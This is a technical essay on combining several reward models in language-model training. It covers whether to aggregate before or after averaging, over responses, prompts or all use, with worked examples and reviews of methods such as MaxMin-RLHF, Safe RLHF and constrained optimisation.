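The reply works only if the scores are on the scale that Harsanyi's first premise requires. On that scale, C should score 0.4 for honesty only if it is exactly as good as a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B.

Most reward models learn instead from people's choices between two responses, using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the more often people choose one response over another, the larger the difference between the responses' scores. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and accurate health information over dangerously wrong advice. The choice frequencies are almost the same, so the model treats the two improvements as about equally large. Wang and colleagues found a related problem at the top of the scale.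 If one response beats a good reference response 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time, training on the raw scores with a KL penalty of strength 1 multiplies the second's probability relative to the first by about ten, even though people might barely notice the difference.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model using only people's choices between responses, however many there are. Suppose one model avoids a medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another makes two answers slightly better, by 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is much better overall. Whitfill and Slocum propose also asking people how much they would pay for the better response. They collected more than 25,000 amounts from five people, who reported that the extra question made labelling about 6–10% slower. A model trained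 on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less error than a model trained only on choices.

This shows that choice frequencies are a poor guide to what people say they would pay, but not that the stated amounts are the right values to use for gambles. Whitfill and Slocum assume that people's utility is linear in money, and the payments were hypothetical. They also asked about responses as a whole, not about honesty or kindness separately. A developer could instead show annotators C and a gamble between A and B, and vary the odds until they judged C and the gamble equally honest.

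This may work for a theory such as utilitarianism, which ranks gambles over welfare. It is less clear what it would mean for conciseness, because an annotator could name odds but nothing about conciseness would make them correct.

### Measures of quality

Many principles, including conciseness, are best understood as measures of quality. Nobody has a claim on behalf of conciseness, and nobody thinks it might be the true moral theory. The aggregation rule uses a response's scores to estimate how good the response is, so it has to be applied to each response before averaging, which supports the ex post order.

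Wang and colleagues take this view when they define the aim of training as producing responses that are good on every property. In their ideal policy, a response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times a power of the probability that it is good on all the properties. If we read the novelist's scores as such probabilities and assume that the judgements are independent, A and B each have no chance of being good on both, and C has a chance of 0.16. The ideal policy always gives C. Alternating between A and B would be pointless, since it would never produce a response that is both honest and kind. (A developer who thinks that extra honesty can make up for missing kindness within a response can use a weighted sum, and the order is again irrelevant.)

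A single system may need more than one of these readings. In the example of the two countries, the developer might add a reward model q that measures accuracy from 0 to 1. Accuracy is a quality of each answer, but the two countries have claims to a fair share of the answers. The developer could combine accuracy with each country's score before averaging, and compare the countries afterwards:

min(E[q(y) r_1(y)], E[q(y) r_2(y)]).

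An account that pleases the first country but scores 0.2 for accuracy would then add only 0.2 to that country's average, and accurate answers to other users could not make up for the low score. The policy could still alternate between accurate accounts that favour different countries.

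## What the average runs over: one response, one prompt or all use

Most of the examples so far have involved a single prompt. A deployed model answers many, so a developer who wants to average first must also decide what to average over. Let x be a prompt and r_i(x, y) the score that reward model i gives to response y. The minimum can go in three places:

Per response: E_x[E_y[min(r_1(x, y), ..., r_n(x, y))]]

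Per prompt: E_x[min(E_y[r_1(x, y)], ..., E_y[r_n(x, y)])]

Over all use: min(E_x[E_y[r_1(x, y)]], ..., E_x[E_y[r_n(x, y)]])

E_y averages over the policy's responses to one prompt, and E_x averages over prompts. Taking the minimum for each response is ex post aggregation. The other two methods both count as ex ante, although they can give completely different results. By Jensen's inequality, a policy's value never decreases from one item in this list to the next.

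Suppose half of a model's users ask for a frank review of a business plan and half ask for comfort after a bereavement. The best review scores (1, 0) on honesty and kindness, and the best message of comfort scores (0, 1). The table compares a policy that always gives each group its best response with two policies for the novelist's question.

| Policy | Per response | Per prompt | Over all use |
|---|---|---|---|
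| Best review and best message of comfort | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A or B at random for the novelist | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always C for the novelist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The policy in the top row always gives the same response to a given prompt, so averaging over samples changes nothing and the per-prompt minimum stays at 0. The minimum over all use is 0.5 because the two kinds of prompt balance each other.

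That 0.5 seems right if candour hardly matters in a message of comfort, since the model then follows each principle where it matters. But a model that is brutally frank with the bereaved and flatters people about to invest their savings also averages 0.5 on both principles. The minimum over all use is the same for both models, because averaging discards which prompt each score came from.

The minimum over all use also depends on how common each kind of prompt is. If nine tenths of the prompts ask for reviews, the averages become 0.9 and 0.1 and the minimum falls to 0.1. Training would then push the reviews towards kindness, although the people who want reviews have not changed. Taking the minimum for each prompt avoids this, because the best policy for one prompt does not depend on how common the others are. In training, the average runs over a chosen set of prompts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues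 (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that what a model learns from curated prompts has to generalise to prompts nobody has collected. A balance between principles on the training set may not hold for a different mix of prompts.

### Where published objectives sit

Williams's rules and the rubric gates work on single responses, as does the geometric mean that Fan and colleagues apply to each episode. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead averages each group's reward over all prompts and then takes the minimum across groups.

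*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that averages over the ways one response to a single prompt could continue. The method steers the model as it writes, without changing the model itself. At each step, it estimates the average reward each reward model would give the finished response if the reference model wrote the rest, and it chooses the next block of text to raise the lowest estimate. After a blunt opening, the method steers towards a kinder ending, which is the compensation that Epstein and Segal's formula avoids.

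A safety limit on average cost can allow many unsafe responses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a model to be helpful subject to a limit on a cost score, where a positive cost means that a response is unsafe. It starts from a limit on every response, which is hard to guarantee, and relaxes it to a limit on the average over prompts and responses. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem this creates "safety compensation". If the response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the response to another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though half its responses are unsafe. They describe a real model with an average cost under the limit and almost half of its responses unsafe. To prevent this, they penalise the average of max(cost, 0), which counts the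 two responses in the example as 0 and 5, so the very safe response no longer offsets the unsafe one.

Ordinary training on people's choices also combines preferences at a particular level, although developers rarely describe it that way. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the standard method ranks the responses to a prompt by how often a random annotator prefers each one to a random alternative. The reward model thus resolves disagreements between annotators separately for each prompt, and training averages the results. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the trained policy gives A 60% of the time, and with a strength of 0.1 it gives A 98% of the time. If the same 40% of annotators are in the minority on every prompt, training favors the other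 group's choice every time. Maximizing the lower of the two groups' average rewards over all use would instead give the smaller group its preferred response on some prompts.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also starts from all use. It measures the utility each person gets from the deployed model, compared with choosing at random between two options, and takes a weighted sum of the results. Because the sum is linear, it comes out the same whether people's utilities are combined for each response, for each prompt or over all use.

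### One run or many

The rule of thumb in multi-objective reinforcement learning is to combine rewards first if the policy runs once and average them first if it runs many times. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), which gives an early statement of the rule, recommends averaging first only if rewards accumulate across runs, for instance because the same person uses the policy each time. Shorter versions of the rule leave out this condition. If each run serves a different person, the survey recommends combining first, however often the policy runs.

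The survey's example compares an even chance of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with a guaranteed (1, 1), much like comparing the mix of A and B with C. Taking the gamble every day yields an average of about 1.5 of each reward per day, but taking it once always leaves one reward at zero.

Later papers mostly average over repeated runs. In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) average each objective before combining them for a commuter who can accept a rare slow day if driving is faster on average. In *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) do the same because their players meet repeatedly.

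The number of times a policy is used does not settle whether to average or combine first, as a commuter example in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) shows. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, and averaging first is right. If the employer insists on punctuality, every journey has to succeed, and combining first is right. The commuter makes the same number of journeys in both cases, so the choice depends on whether a good run can make up for a bad one. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) makes a similar point by tying the choice to how critical the policy's decisions are.

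Many people use a model more than once but not a large number of times. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) studies an objective that applies a nonlinear function to the average over n runs. The paper bounds the loss from training as if the policy would run infinitely many times when it will run only n times, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

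The novelist's even mix of A and B behaves the same way. Suppose a user receives n independent answers and we take the lower of that user's average honesty and average kindness. The expected value of this lower average is 0 for one answer, 0.25 for two, 0.38 for ten and 0.46 for a hundred. At sixteen answers it passes 0.4, the value of always giving C. By this measure, C is better for someone who asks about one novel, but the mix becomes better within four months for someone who brings the model a chapter a week. A model that remembered its earlier answers could follow A with B and reach 0.5 after two. Mutti and colleagues likewise question, for small numbers of runs, the usual assumption that a policy can ignore its own history.

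### Effects on several timescales

The rule of thumb assumes that each problem has one timescale, but Mertens and colleagues argue that a problem can have several. In their example, a large dose of a toxic substance in a day does immediate harm, a moderate dose every day does harm over a month, and a small dose does harm over years. An employer who plans for only one of these timescales can miss the harm on the others.

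In their numerical version, three workers share three tasks for 30 days. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the workers have skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the worker's skill, plus some random variation. There are three utility functions:

- The acute function applies to each day's dose. For each worker it is close to 1 for doses well under 25 and close to 0 for doses well over 25.
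- The episodic function has the same shape, with a gentler slope and a threshold of 400 for the month. It applies either to each month's actual total (ex post) or to the average monthly total (ex ante).
- The combined function multiplies the acute function, averaged over days, by both versions of the episodic function.

The acute and episodic functions sum the three workers' values, so each has a maximum of 3. Without the random variation, the formulas give these values for three schedules.

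| Schedule | Monthly doses | Acute | Episodic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most skilled worker on the most toxic task, least skilled on the mildest | 525, 300, 240 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
| Least skilled worker always on the most toxic task | 188, 120, 1,680 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 7.9 |
| Rotation that gives everyone the same total | 406 each | about 2.7 | 1.40 | about 5.3 |

The top row, which involves no training, supports their argument. No worker's daily dose exceeds 17.5, so a planner who checks only single days sees no problem, but the most skilled worker's total dose for the month is well above 400.

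Their training results are harder to interpret because only some of them match the table. As expected from the table, training on single days kept the workers on the tasks that matched their skills, and training on the average month sacrificed the least skilled worker. Training on actual months produced a rotation that kept everyone near 400, and training on the combined function mostly put the least skilled worker on the most toxic task. Neither of these last two results has the highest value in the table. The monthly totals vary little by chance, so the ex ante and ex post versions of the episodic function should favour nearly the same schedule. Mertens and colleagues, who call the experiment a proof of concept, used a different learning algorithm for each criterion, which probably accounts for some of the differences.

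Mertens and colleagues treat the sacrifice as a sign that the employer needs more staff or better protection, since no schedule keeps all three workers safe over the long term. A rotation can do no better than equal doses of 406. But the sacrifice also comes from adding up the workers' values, because one badly poisoned worker lowers the total by at most 1 and lets the other two stay safe. If each schedule is instead scored by its worst-off worker, the rotation is worth 0.47, the matched schedule 0.08 and the sacrifice 0. We therefore still have to decide how to treat the parties after choosing the right timescale.

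They expect such problems to be common. A company may want a low average waiting time but still lose its reputation if a few customers wait for hours. Radiotherapy spreads a dose over several sessions to spare healthy organs, but the total must be large enough to kill the tumour.

### Who bears the spread

The same applies when a language model answers a medical question. If the model gives A or B at random, the average honesty of a million answers will almost certainly lie within 0.002 of 0.5. The variation therefore averages out for the developer, but a patient who asks once gets only one of the two answers.

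The spread can be large for real models. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) had each of several models answer 60 medical cases ten times and compared the worst of the ten scores with the overall score. The worst score was lower by about a third for MedGPT, a specialised medical model, and by two thirds for Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B. Each patient would get only one answer, so these figures describe the unluckiest of ten patients with the same case. The models date from mid-2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how well current ones answer. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was also about a third lower on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

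For people who use a model every day, by contrast, a weak draft on Monday matters little if Tuesday's is good. The natural average for them runs over the answers that one person receives, which is neither the per-prompt average nor the average over all use. In the example of the reviews and the messages of comfort, each user averages 0.5 on honesty and on kindness if every user asks for both equally often. If half the users ask only for reviews and the rest only for comfort, each user gets either only bluntness or only comfort. The minimum of the two averages over all use is 0.5 in both cases, so a developer has to know which prompts come from the same person to tell the cases apart.

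Some effects appear only across many responses. If a model tells everyone the same account of the war between the two countries, public opinion may shift even though each answer is accurate and harmless. That harm falls on no single reader, and a per-response score cannot measure it, so the relevant average is over all use, or over everyone who asks about the war.

If every response scores at least 0.3 on each principle, the averages for each prompt and over all use are also at least 0.3, whereas a good average over all use guarantees nothing about the response one reader gets. Suppose the model could also answer both the request for a review and the request for comfort with responses that score (0.3, 0.3). Always giving these would guarantee the minimum but lower the average on each principle from 0.5 to 0.3. That loss seems justified where a bad answer can injure someone, and excessive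 where it only disappoints.

A developer can therefore apply different principles at different levels. They could penalize dangerous advice in each response, with a penalty like that of Peng and colleagues, and score the balance between the two countries' accounts as a minimum over all answers about the war.

The model can also reduce the spread by asking a question before it answers. Park and colleagues tested this with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. A simulated assistant had to guess which kinds each person liked and could first ask about any of them. The penalty was 0.3 for each question and 1 for each wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility, but mostly served people with common tastes. When the objective gave much more weight to the worst-off users, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. A question helps most when the spread comes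 from not knowing what the person wants. A novelist can say whether they want bluntness or encouragement, but a patient asking whether two medicines are safe together cannot supply the missing fact.

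## How each order is trained

Ex post aggregation needs no new training method, since the combined score of each response can serve as its reward in an algorithm such as GRPO. Ex ante aggregation is harder, because f(J_1(π), ..., J_n(π)) assigns no reward to a single response. A response's contribution depends on the policy's average score under each principle.

### The best policy under an ex post rule

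With a KL penalty, the best policy for any reward has a simple formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives it for a single reward model, and *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) states it for any function of the prompt and response, which covers a minimum or a product of scores. Write f(y) for the combined score of response y, and let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(f(y)/β) / Z,

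where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for f(y) and substituting it into the training objective gives

E[f(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*.

In the novelist example, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the formula multiplies C's probability by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 54.6, and leaves A and B unchanged before rescaling, which gives C a share of about 96% (54.6/56.6). The result depends on how often the reference policy gives C. If it gave C only 1% of the time and split the rest between A and B, the same training would raise C to only 36%.

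### The ex ante gradient

For a smooth rule f, the chain rule turns the ex ante objective into a weighted sum:

∇f(J_1, ..., J_n) = w_1 ∇J_1 + ... + w_n ∇J_n, with w_i = ∂f/∂J_i.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. The gradient of an expected reward is the average of r_i(y) ∇log π(y), so

∇f(J_1, ..., J_n) = E[(w_1 r_1(y) + ... + w_n r_n(y)) ∇log π(y)].

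A standard algorithm follows this gradient when it trains on the weighted sum inside the brackets. The only difference is that the weights change with the policy, because each weight is the rate at which f increases with J_i at the current averages.

*Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2021) gives an algorithm for this. In each round, the algorithm samples one batch of episodes to estimate the averages and compute the weights, then samples a separate batch to estimate the gradient with those weights, and takes one gradient step.

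For the logarithm of the Nash product, the weight on reward model i is 1/(J_i − d_i), where J_i is its current average score and d_i is its score at the disagreement point. If the current averages are 0.68 for honesty and 0.28 for kindness and both disagreement scores are zero, the weights are about 1.5 and 3.6, so a point of kindness counts for 2.4 times as much as a point of honesty. If the disagreement point is the reference policy, where training begins, both gains J_i − d_i start at zero and the weights are infinite. One solution is to raise the smaller gain until both are positive, then switch to the Nash product.

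If f is concave, the best policy under a KL penalty has the same exponential form as before, with the weighted sum in place of f(y) and the weights evaluated at that policy. A developer who knew those weights in advance could get the same model by training on a fixed weighted sum. The ex post minimum has no such equivalent here, because no weighted sum with nonnegative weights scores C above both alternatives. With a uniform reference policy, training on such a sum cannot raise C's probability above its initial one third, whatever the value of β.

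### The minimum and MaxMin-RLHF

The minimum is not smooth where two averages tie. Everywhere else its gradient puts all the weight on the lowest average, which is the rule that Chakraborty and colleagues use in MaxMin-RLHF. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. **Inputs.** It takes a dataset of people's choices between responses, starting parameters for one reward model per group of people, and a starting policy.
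2. **Reward learning.** Nobody has labelled which group each annotator belongs to. The algorithm matches each annotator to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, refits each reward model to its own annotators, and repeats until the fit converges.
3. **Finding the worst-off group.** It computes the current policy's expected reward under each reward model and picks the lowest.
4. **Updating the policy.** It uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that keeps each update small) to raise that group's expected reward, minus the KL penalty.
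5. **Output.** It repeats steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds and returns the last policy.

With principle reward models, a developer can skip step 2, because the reward models already exist.

To see how this differs from ex post training, suppose the model answers the novelist four times and produces A, A, B and C. Honesty averages 0.6 over the batch and kindness 0.35, so the ex ante method rewards only kindness. The table gives each response's reward minus the batch mean, as in GRPO.

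| Response | Ex post minimum | Ex ante minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| B | −0.10 | +0.65 |
| C | +0.30 | +0.05 |

The ex post update makes C more likely and treats A and B alike. The ex ante update mainly makes B more likely, because this batch scored low on kindness. If the batch had two Bs and one A, the ex ante update would mainly make A more likely.

If step 4 ran to completion with β = 0.1, choosing honesty in one round would produce a policy that gives A 99.7% of the time. The algorithm would then choose kindness in the next round, producing a policy that gives B 99.7% of the time, and would keep switching between the two. With small updates, the policy stays near a balance between A and B, and each reward model's share of the rounds acts as its weight.

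Those weights can also be found directly. The lowest of several numbers equals their smallest possible weighted average, so maximising the minimum means finding the policy that does best against the least favourable weights. The objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, which lets us choose the weights first and apply the exponential formula to the policy. What remains is called the dual problem: choose nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and minimise

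β log Σ_y π_ref(y) exp((w_1 r_1(y) + ... + w_n r_n(y))/β).

The slope of this expression in w_i is J_i under the policy the weights produce, so minimising it moves weight away from reward models on which the policy already scores well. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, weights of 0.6 on honesty and 0.4 on kindness give average scores of 0.83 and 0.15, and the expression equals 0.514. Equal weights give equal average scores and the lowest value, 0.476.

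| Policy at β = 0.1 | A | B | C | Expected reward on each principle | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the ex post minimum | 2% | 2% | 96% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Best for the ex ante minimum | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The ex post policy ends up much further from the reference policy, because it has to move nearly all the probability onto one response. The dual also corrects for an uneven reference policy. If the reference policy gave A probability 0.6 and B and C probability 0.2 each, the best weights would be about 0.445 on honesty and 0.555 on kindness, and A and B would each end up with probability 0.45.

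### Why weights alone cannot select a mixture

Without the KL penalty, solving the dual still gives the right weights, but those weights no longer determine a single policy. At equal weights, A, B and every mix of them tie, as they did under the plain sum. At any other weights, either A or B scores highest. No weights therefore single out the even mix, the only policy that reaches the best minimum.

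Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the survey example from the previous section to show the problem. An agent can earn (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1) at every step. Solving for the weights gives one half each and a correct value of 1.5 per step. The first two actions tie for best under those weights, but an agent that always takes the same one has a minimum of 0. The paper adds an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over several actions, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. The bonus breaks the tie in favour of the even mix. In the novelist example, with β as the strength of the bonus, A and B each get a probability of 1/(2 + exp(−0.1/β)), which is 42% at β = 0.1 and approaches one half as β shrinks.

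A very small β brings back part of the difficulty, because small errors in the weights then have large effects. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy gives A 1.2 times as often as B at β = 0.1, and 7.4 times as often at β = 0.01.

Another remedy is to average the policies from successive rounds, as *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) does for language models. The developer sets a target, such as an average of at least 0.5 on every principle. In each round, the algorithm finds the point meeting the target that is closest to the running average of the expected rewards. It uses the direction from the running average to that point as the weights and trains on the weighted sum. In the novelist example without a KL penalty, suppose the first round produces A. The running average is then (1, 0) and the closest point meeting the target is (1,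 0.5), so the second round puts all the weight on kindness and produces B. Averaging the two policies gives the even mix.

Deploying such an average is awkward because averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not average their probabilities. The developer would have to keep every round's model and draw one at random for each response. Xiong and Singh's practical version instead averages the weights from round to round. This is reasonable with a KL penalty, because nearby weights then give similar policies.

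Their practical version also avoids retraining in each round. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards (with weights that add up to 1) is proportional to the product of the best policies for each reward model alone, each raised to the power of its weight. At β = 0.1, a model trained on honesty alone gives A 99.7% of the time, a model trained on kindness alone gives B 99.7% of the time, and both give C about 0.25% of the time. Multiplying the square roots of their probabilities and rescaling gives the 42–42–16 mix. A developer who changes an ex ante rule can therefore reuse the single-principle models, but a new ex post rule needs a new training run.

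Xiong and Singh's paper also switches from one order to the other. It introduces its nonlinear rules as rewards for individual responses, then optimises the same rules applied to expected rewards, which it describes as an alternative measure of performance. For the novelist, the two measures lead to opposite policies.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes its weights during training, but it is not ex ante aggregation. It computes the weights from the gradients of the expected rewards, looking for a direction that improves all of them at once. It first divides each gradient by its length, or the square of its length, to stop one objective from dominating. Training stops when no direction improves every reward. Without a KL penalty, every mix of A and B meets that condition, including always giving A, so any balance between the principles depends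 on where training began and the path it took, not on a stated rule. The method also needs a separate gradient for each objective, which takes so much computation that the paper uses only the gradients of the model's last layer. An ex ante rule needs just one gradient, because its weights are plain numbers that enter the reward.

### Estimating the averages

An ex ante method has to estimate J_1, ..., J_n from samples, and if the rule is nonlinear, random error in the estimates causes bias. Under the crossed policy, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, both averages are 0.5, so for the log of the product, the correct weight on each principle is 1/0.5 = 2. If the algorithm estimates each average from one response, the weight is 1/0.9 or 1/0.1, so the average weight is 5.56. The average weight falls to 2.16 with ten responses and 2.01 with a hundred.

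Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with a batch of size B this bias is at most of order 1/√B when the weights change gradually with the averages, and of order 1/B when f is smoother, as the log is away from zero. Under the weaker condition, earlier methods needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ to come within ε of the best policy, so halving the error took 16 times as many samples. Ganesh and Aggarwal reduce this to 1/ε², the usual rate for a single reward, with a technique called multi-level Monte Carlo. The algorithm chooses a level q with probability 1/2^q, samples 2^q responses, and computes the weight once from all of them and once from the first half. It multiplies the difference by 2^q and adds it to the weight from a single response. On average, the intermediate levels cancel, leaving the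 weight that the largest allowed batch would have given. With a largest batch of 1,024 responses, the method uses about ten on average.

These results exclude the minimum, because its weights jump between 0 and 1 when a different average becomes the lowest. The Kolm function is a smooth substitute. Applied to the averages, it gives reward model i a weight proportional to exp(−J_i/T). With T = 0.1 and averages of 0.50 and 0.45, the weights are 0.38 and 0.62, and a small error in either average shifts them only slightly.

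A small batch can change the order of aggregation. Suppose a developer computes the lower of the two average scores in each batch and rewards every response in the batch with that number. With one response per batch, this is the ex post minimum. Larger batches raise the expected reward of the even mix of A and B, as more answers per user did, but the mix overtakes C only when the batch reaches sixteen. With smaller batches, a developer who intends to average first would be training towards C.

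Bai and colleagues use a separate batch to set the weights, which prevents a related error. If the algorithm sampled a single A and used it both to set the weights and to compute the gradient, A's kindness score would be 0, so the algorithm would put all the weight on kindness and give A a reward of 0. It would treat B the same way, and only C would get a nonzero reward. With separate batches, the weights do not depend on which responses happen to be sampled for the gradient.

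A developer can instead keep a running estimate of each J_i that combines recent batches. This estimate lags behind the policy, so the developer has to discount old batches about as fast as the policy changes. Xiong and Singh's running average weights all rounds equally, which suits their theoretical algorithm because it returns the average of all the rounds' policies. The same average would be misleading for a method that returns the last round's policy.

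Taking the minimum of the reward models' averages across all use requires only one estimate per reward model, and every batch of prompts can contribute to it. Taking the minimum within each prompt requires separate averages and weights for every prompt, and a GRPO group of eight responses gives only a rough average.

Ex post training avoids these problems, since each response's reward is complete as soon as the response is. It is more exposed to errors in the reward models themselves. Suppose two reward models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a response whose true scores are (0.5, 0.5). The lower measured score averages 0.44, and with twelve such reward models the lowest averages 0.34. Sampling more responses does not reduce this bias, because the errors enter before the averaging. A response with true scores of (0.48, 0.9) would still have a lower measured score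 of about 0.48, so it would usually rank above the better one. Under the ex ante order, independent errors in the scores cancel out over many responses. (Neither order protects against errors that the policy learns to exploit, although a response has to fool every reward model to raise its ex post minimum.)

### Floors on the averages

Maximising some principles while keeping the average of others at or above a floor is also an ex ante objective. Safe RLHF does much the same with its cost limit. The usual method gives each floor a multiplier, a weight that grows while the average is below the floor and shrinks towards zero while it is above. Suppose a developer wants the most honesty with an average kindness of at least 0.3, again with a uniform reference and β = 0.1. The multiplier settles at about 0.91, and the policy gives A 66% of the time, B 27% and C 6%, with an average honesty of 0.69.

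In practice, the policy and the multipliers change together, and their updates can fail to converge. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a problem in which one player raises the product xy by changing x and the other lowers it by changing y. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both players take ordinary gradient steps at the same time, the point (x, y) spirals away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step, reaching about 145 times its initial value after 1,000 steps. Methods of this kind generally guarantee convergence only for the average over all rounds, which is little use to a developer who deploys the last model.

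Their optimistic method adds a prediction to each round. It uses the previous multipliers to compute a tentative policy, and the previous policy to compute tentative multipliers. It then updates the policy using the tentative multipliers, and the multipliers using the tentative policy, which damps the rotation. They prove that the last policy converges to the best one if the algorithm can set the probability of every response directly, the scores are bounded, the reference policy gives every response some probability, and some policy exceeds all the floors. A neural network cannot represent every distribution, so in that case they prove only that the last policy ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on the estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

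### Tasks with many steps

The methods so far score each response once, at the end. An agent that works through a task in many steps can collect rewards along the way, which makes the ex post order much harder to optimise. Fan and colleagues study maximising the expected Nash welfare, here the geometric mean of the parties' total rewards. They prove that, unless P = NP, there is a fixed factor such that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy within that factor of the best one.

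Their proof turns a known hard problem, dividing indivisible items among people, into a task where an agent gives out the items one at a time. Suppose two people both value five items at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. The even split, 8 + 7 against 6 + 5 + 4, gives the highest product of their totals. Finding a good division becomes hard with more people who value the items differently. In the two-person example, if averaging comes first, the agent doesn't have to find the even split, because it can toss a coin for each item and each person's expected total is 15.

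The same difference holds in general. A party's expected total reward is a sum over situations and actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Maximising a concave function of such sums is a standard convex optimisation problem. Mandal and Gan show that the policies with the best minimum, generalised Gini welfare or Nash product of expected rewards can all be computed efficiently when the agent knows how its environment works. When the agent has to learn this, their lower bound on the cumulative loss grows exponentially with the number of parties for the Nash product, but not for the other two rules. Much of that growth comes from the scale on which the loss is measured. If each party's total can reach H, the product of n totals can reach H^n, and the loss grows with it. For a single response with scores between 0 and 1, the product cannot exceed 1, so this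 effect disappears.

The hardness result describes the worst case and does not rule out good ex post policies in practice. It does mean that the agent has to remember the rewards it has already earned, because the best action in the same situation can depend on them. Suppose a model reviews two chapters for the novelist, each principle's scores are added across the reviews, and the rule is the product of the two totals. If the first review was A, the totals are (1, 0), and the best second review is B, with a product of 1 against 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56 for C and 0 for A. If the first review was C, the best second review is C, with a product of 0.64 against 0.56 for A or B.

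*AETDICE* handles both orders with one method that learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. It adds the running totals to the description of each situation and rewards each step with the change in the combined score, f(totals after the step) − f(totals before it). These changes add up to the combined score of the whole episode, so an ordinary algorithm can optimise an ex post rule. For an ex ante rule, the method chooses how often the policy should take each recorded step, relative to how often that step appears in the data, and penalises straying too far from the data.

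Its general objective is G(E[F(R)]), where R is the vector of total rewards, F is a set of functions applied within each episode, and G is a concave function applied to the averages of their outputs. The objective is ex ante when F leaves the totals unchanged and ex post when G is a plain sum. The objective for the two countries' accounts of a war uses both F and G, multiplying each country's score by accuracy and then taking the minimum of the two averages. For single responses, the developer can train on this objective simply by treating the two products as new reward models and using any of the ex ante methods on them.

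## What experiments with language models show

Between 2024 and 2026, six studies trained language models on several rewards and compared ways of combining them. None compared applying the same rule before and after averaging on the same model, so the evidence about the order is indirect. All the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026. To tell which order a study used, a reader has to check its formula or pseudocode, because researchers use "maximin" and "Nash" both for rules that they apply to single responses and for rules that they apply to averages.

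### Rules applied to each response

In 2024, Williams ran the broadest comparison of aggregation rules. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on about a dozen principles. Williams trained one reward model on the comparisons for each principle, then used the reward models to train five language models, from GPT-2-medium to Llama-2-7B. Williams tested seven rules, all applied ex post: a weighted sum, the minimum, the soft minimum, the one-third quantile, the median, the geometric mean, and the mean score minus a multiple of the variance between scores.

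One test measured how often the combined score agreed with people's choices in a dataset of response pairs. Every rule beat a single reward model, and none stood out. This test scores fixed pairs, with no policy and no averaging over samples, so it could not have distinguished combining before averaging from combining after. In the other test, Williams trained GPT-2-medium with each rule and asked GPT-4-Turbo which of two trained models had answered a prompt better. Every rule clearly beat the single reward model, but the differences between rules were indistinguishable from noise.

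That null result comes from one small model released in 2019. Human raters made more than 8,000 judgements comparing versions of Llama-2-7B, but all of those versions used a weighted sum or a single reward model. The advantage of splitting the reward was also smaller in larger models.

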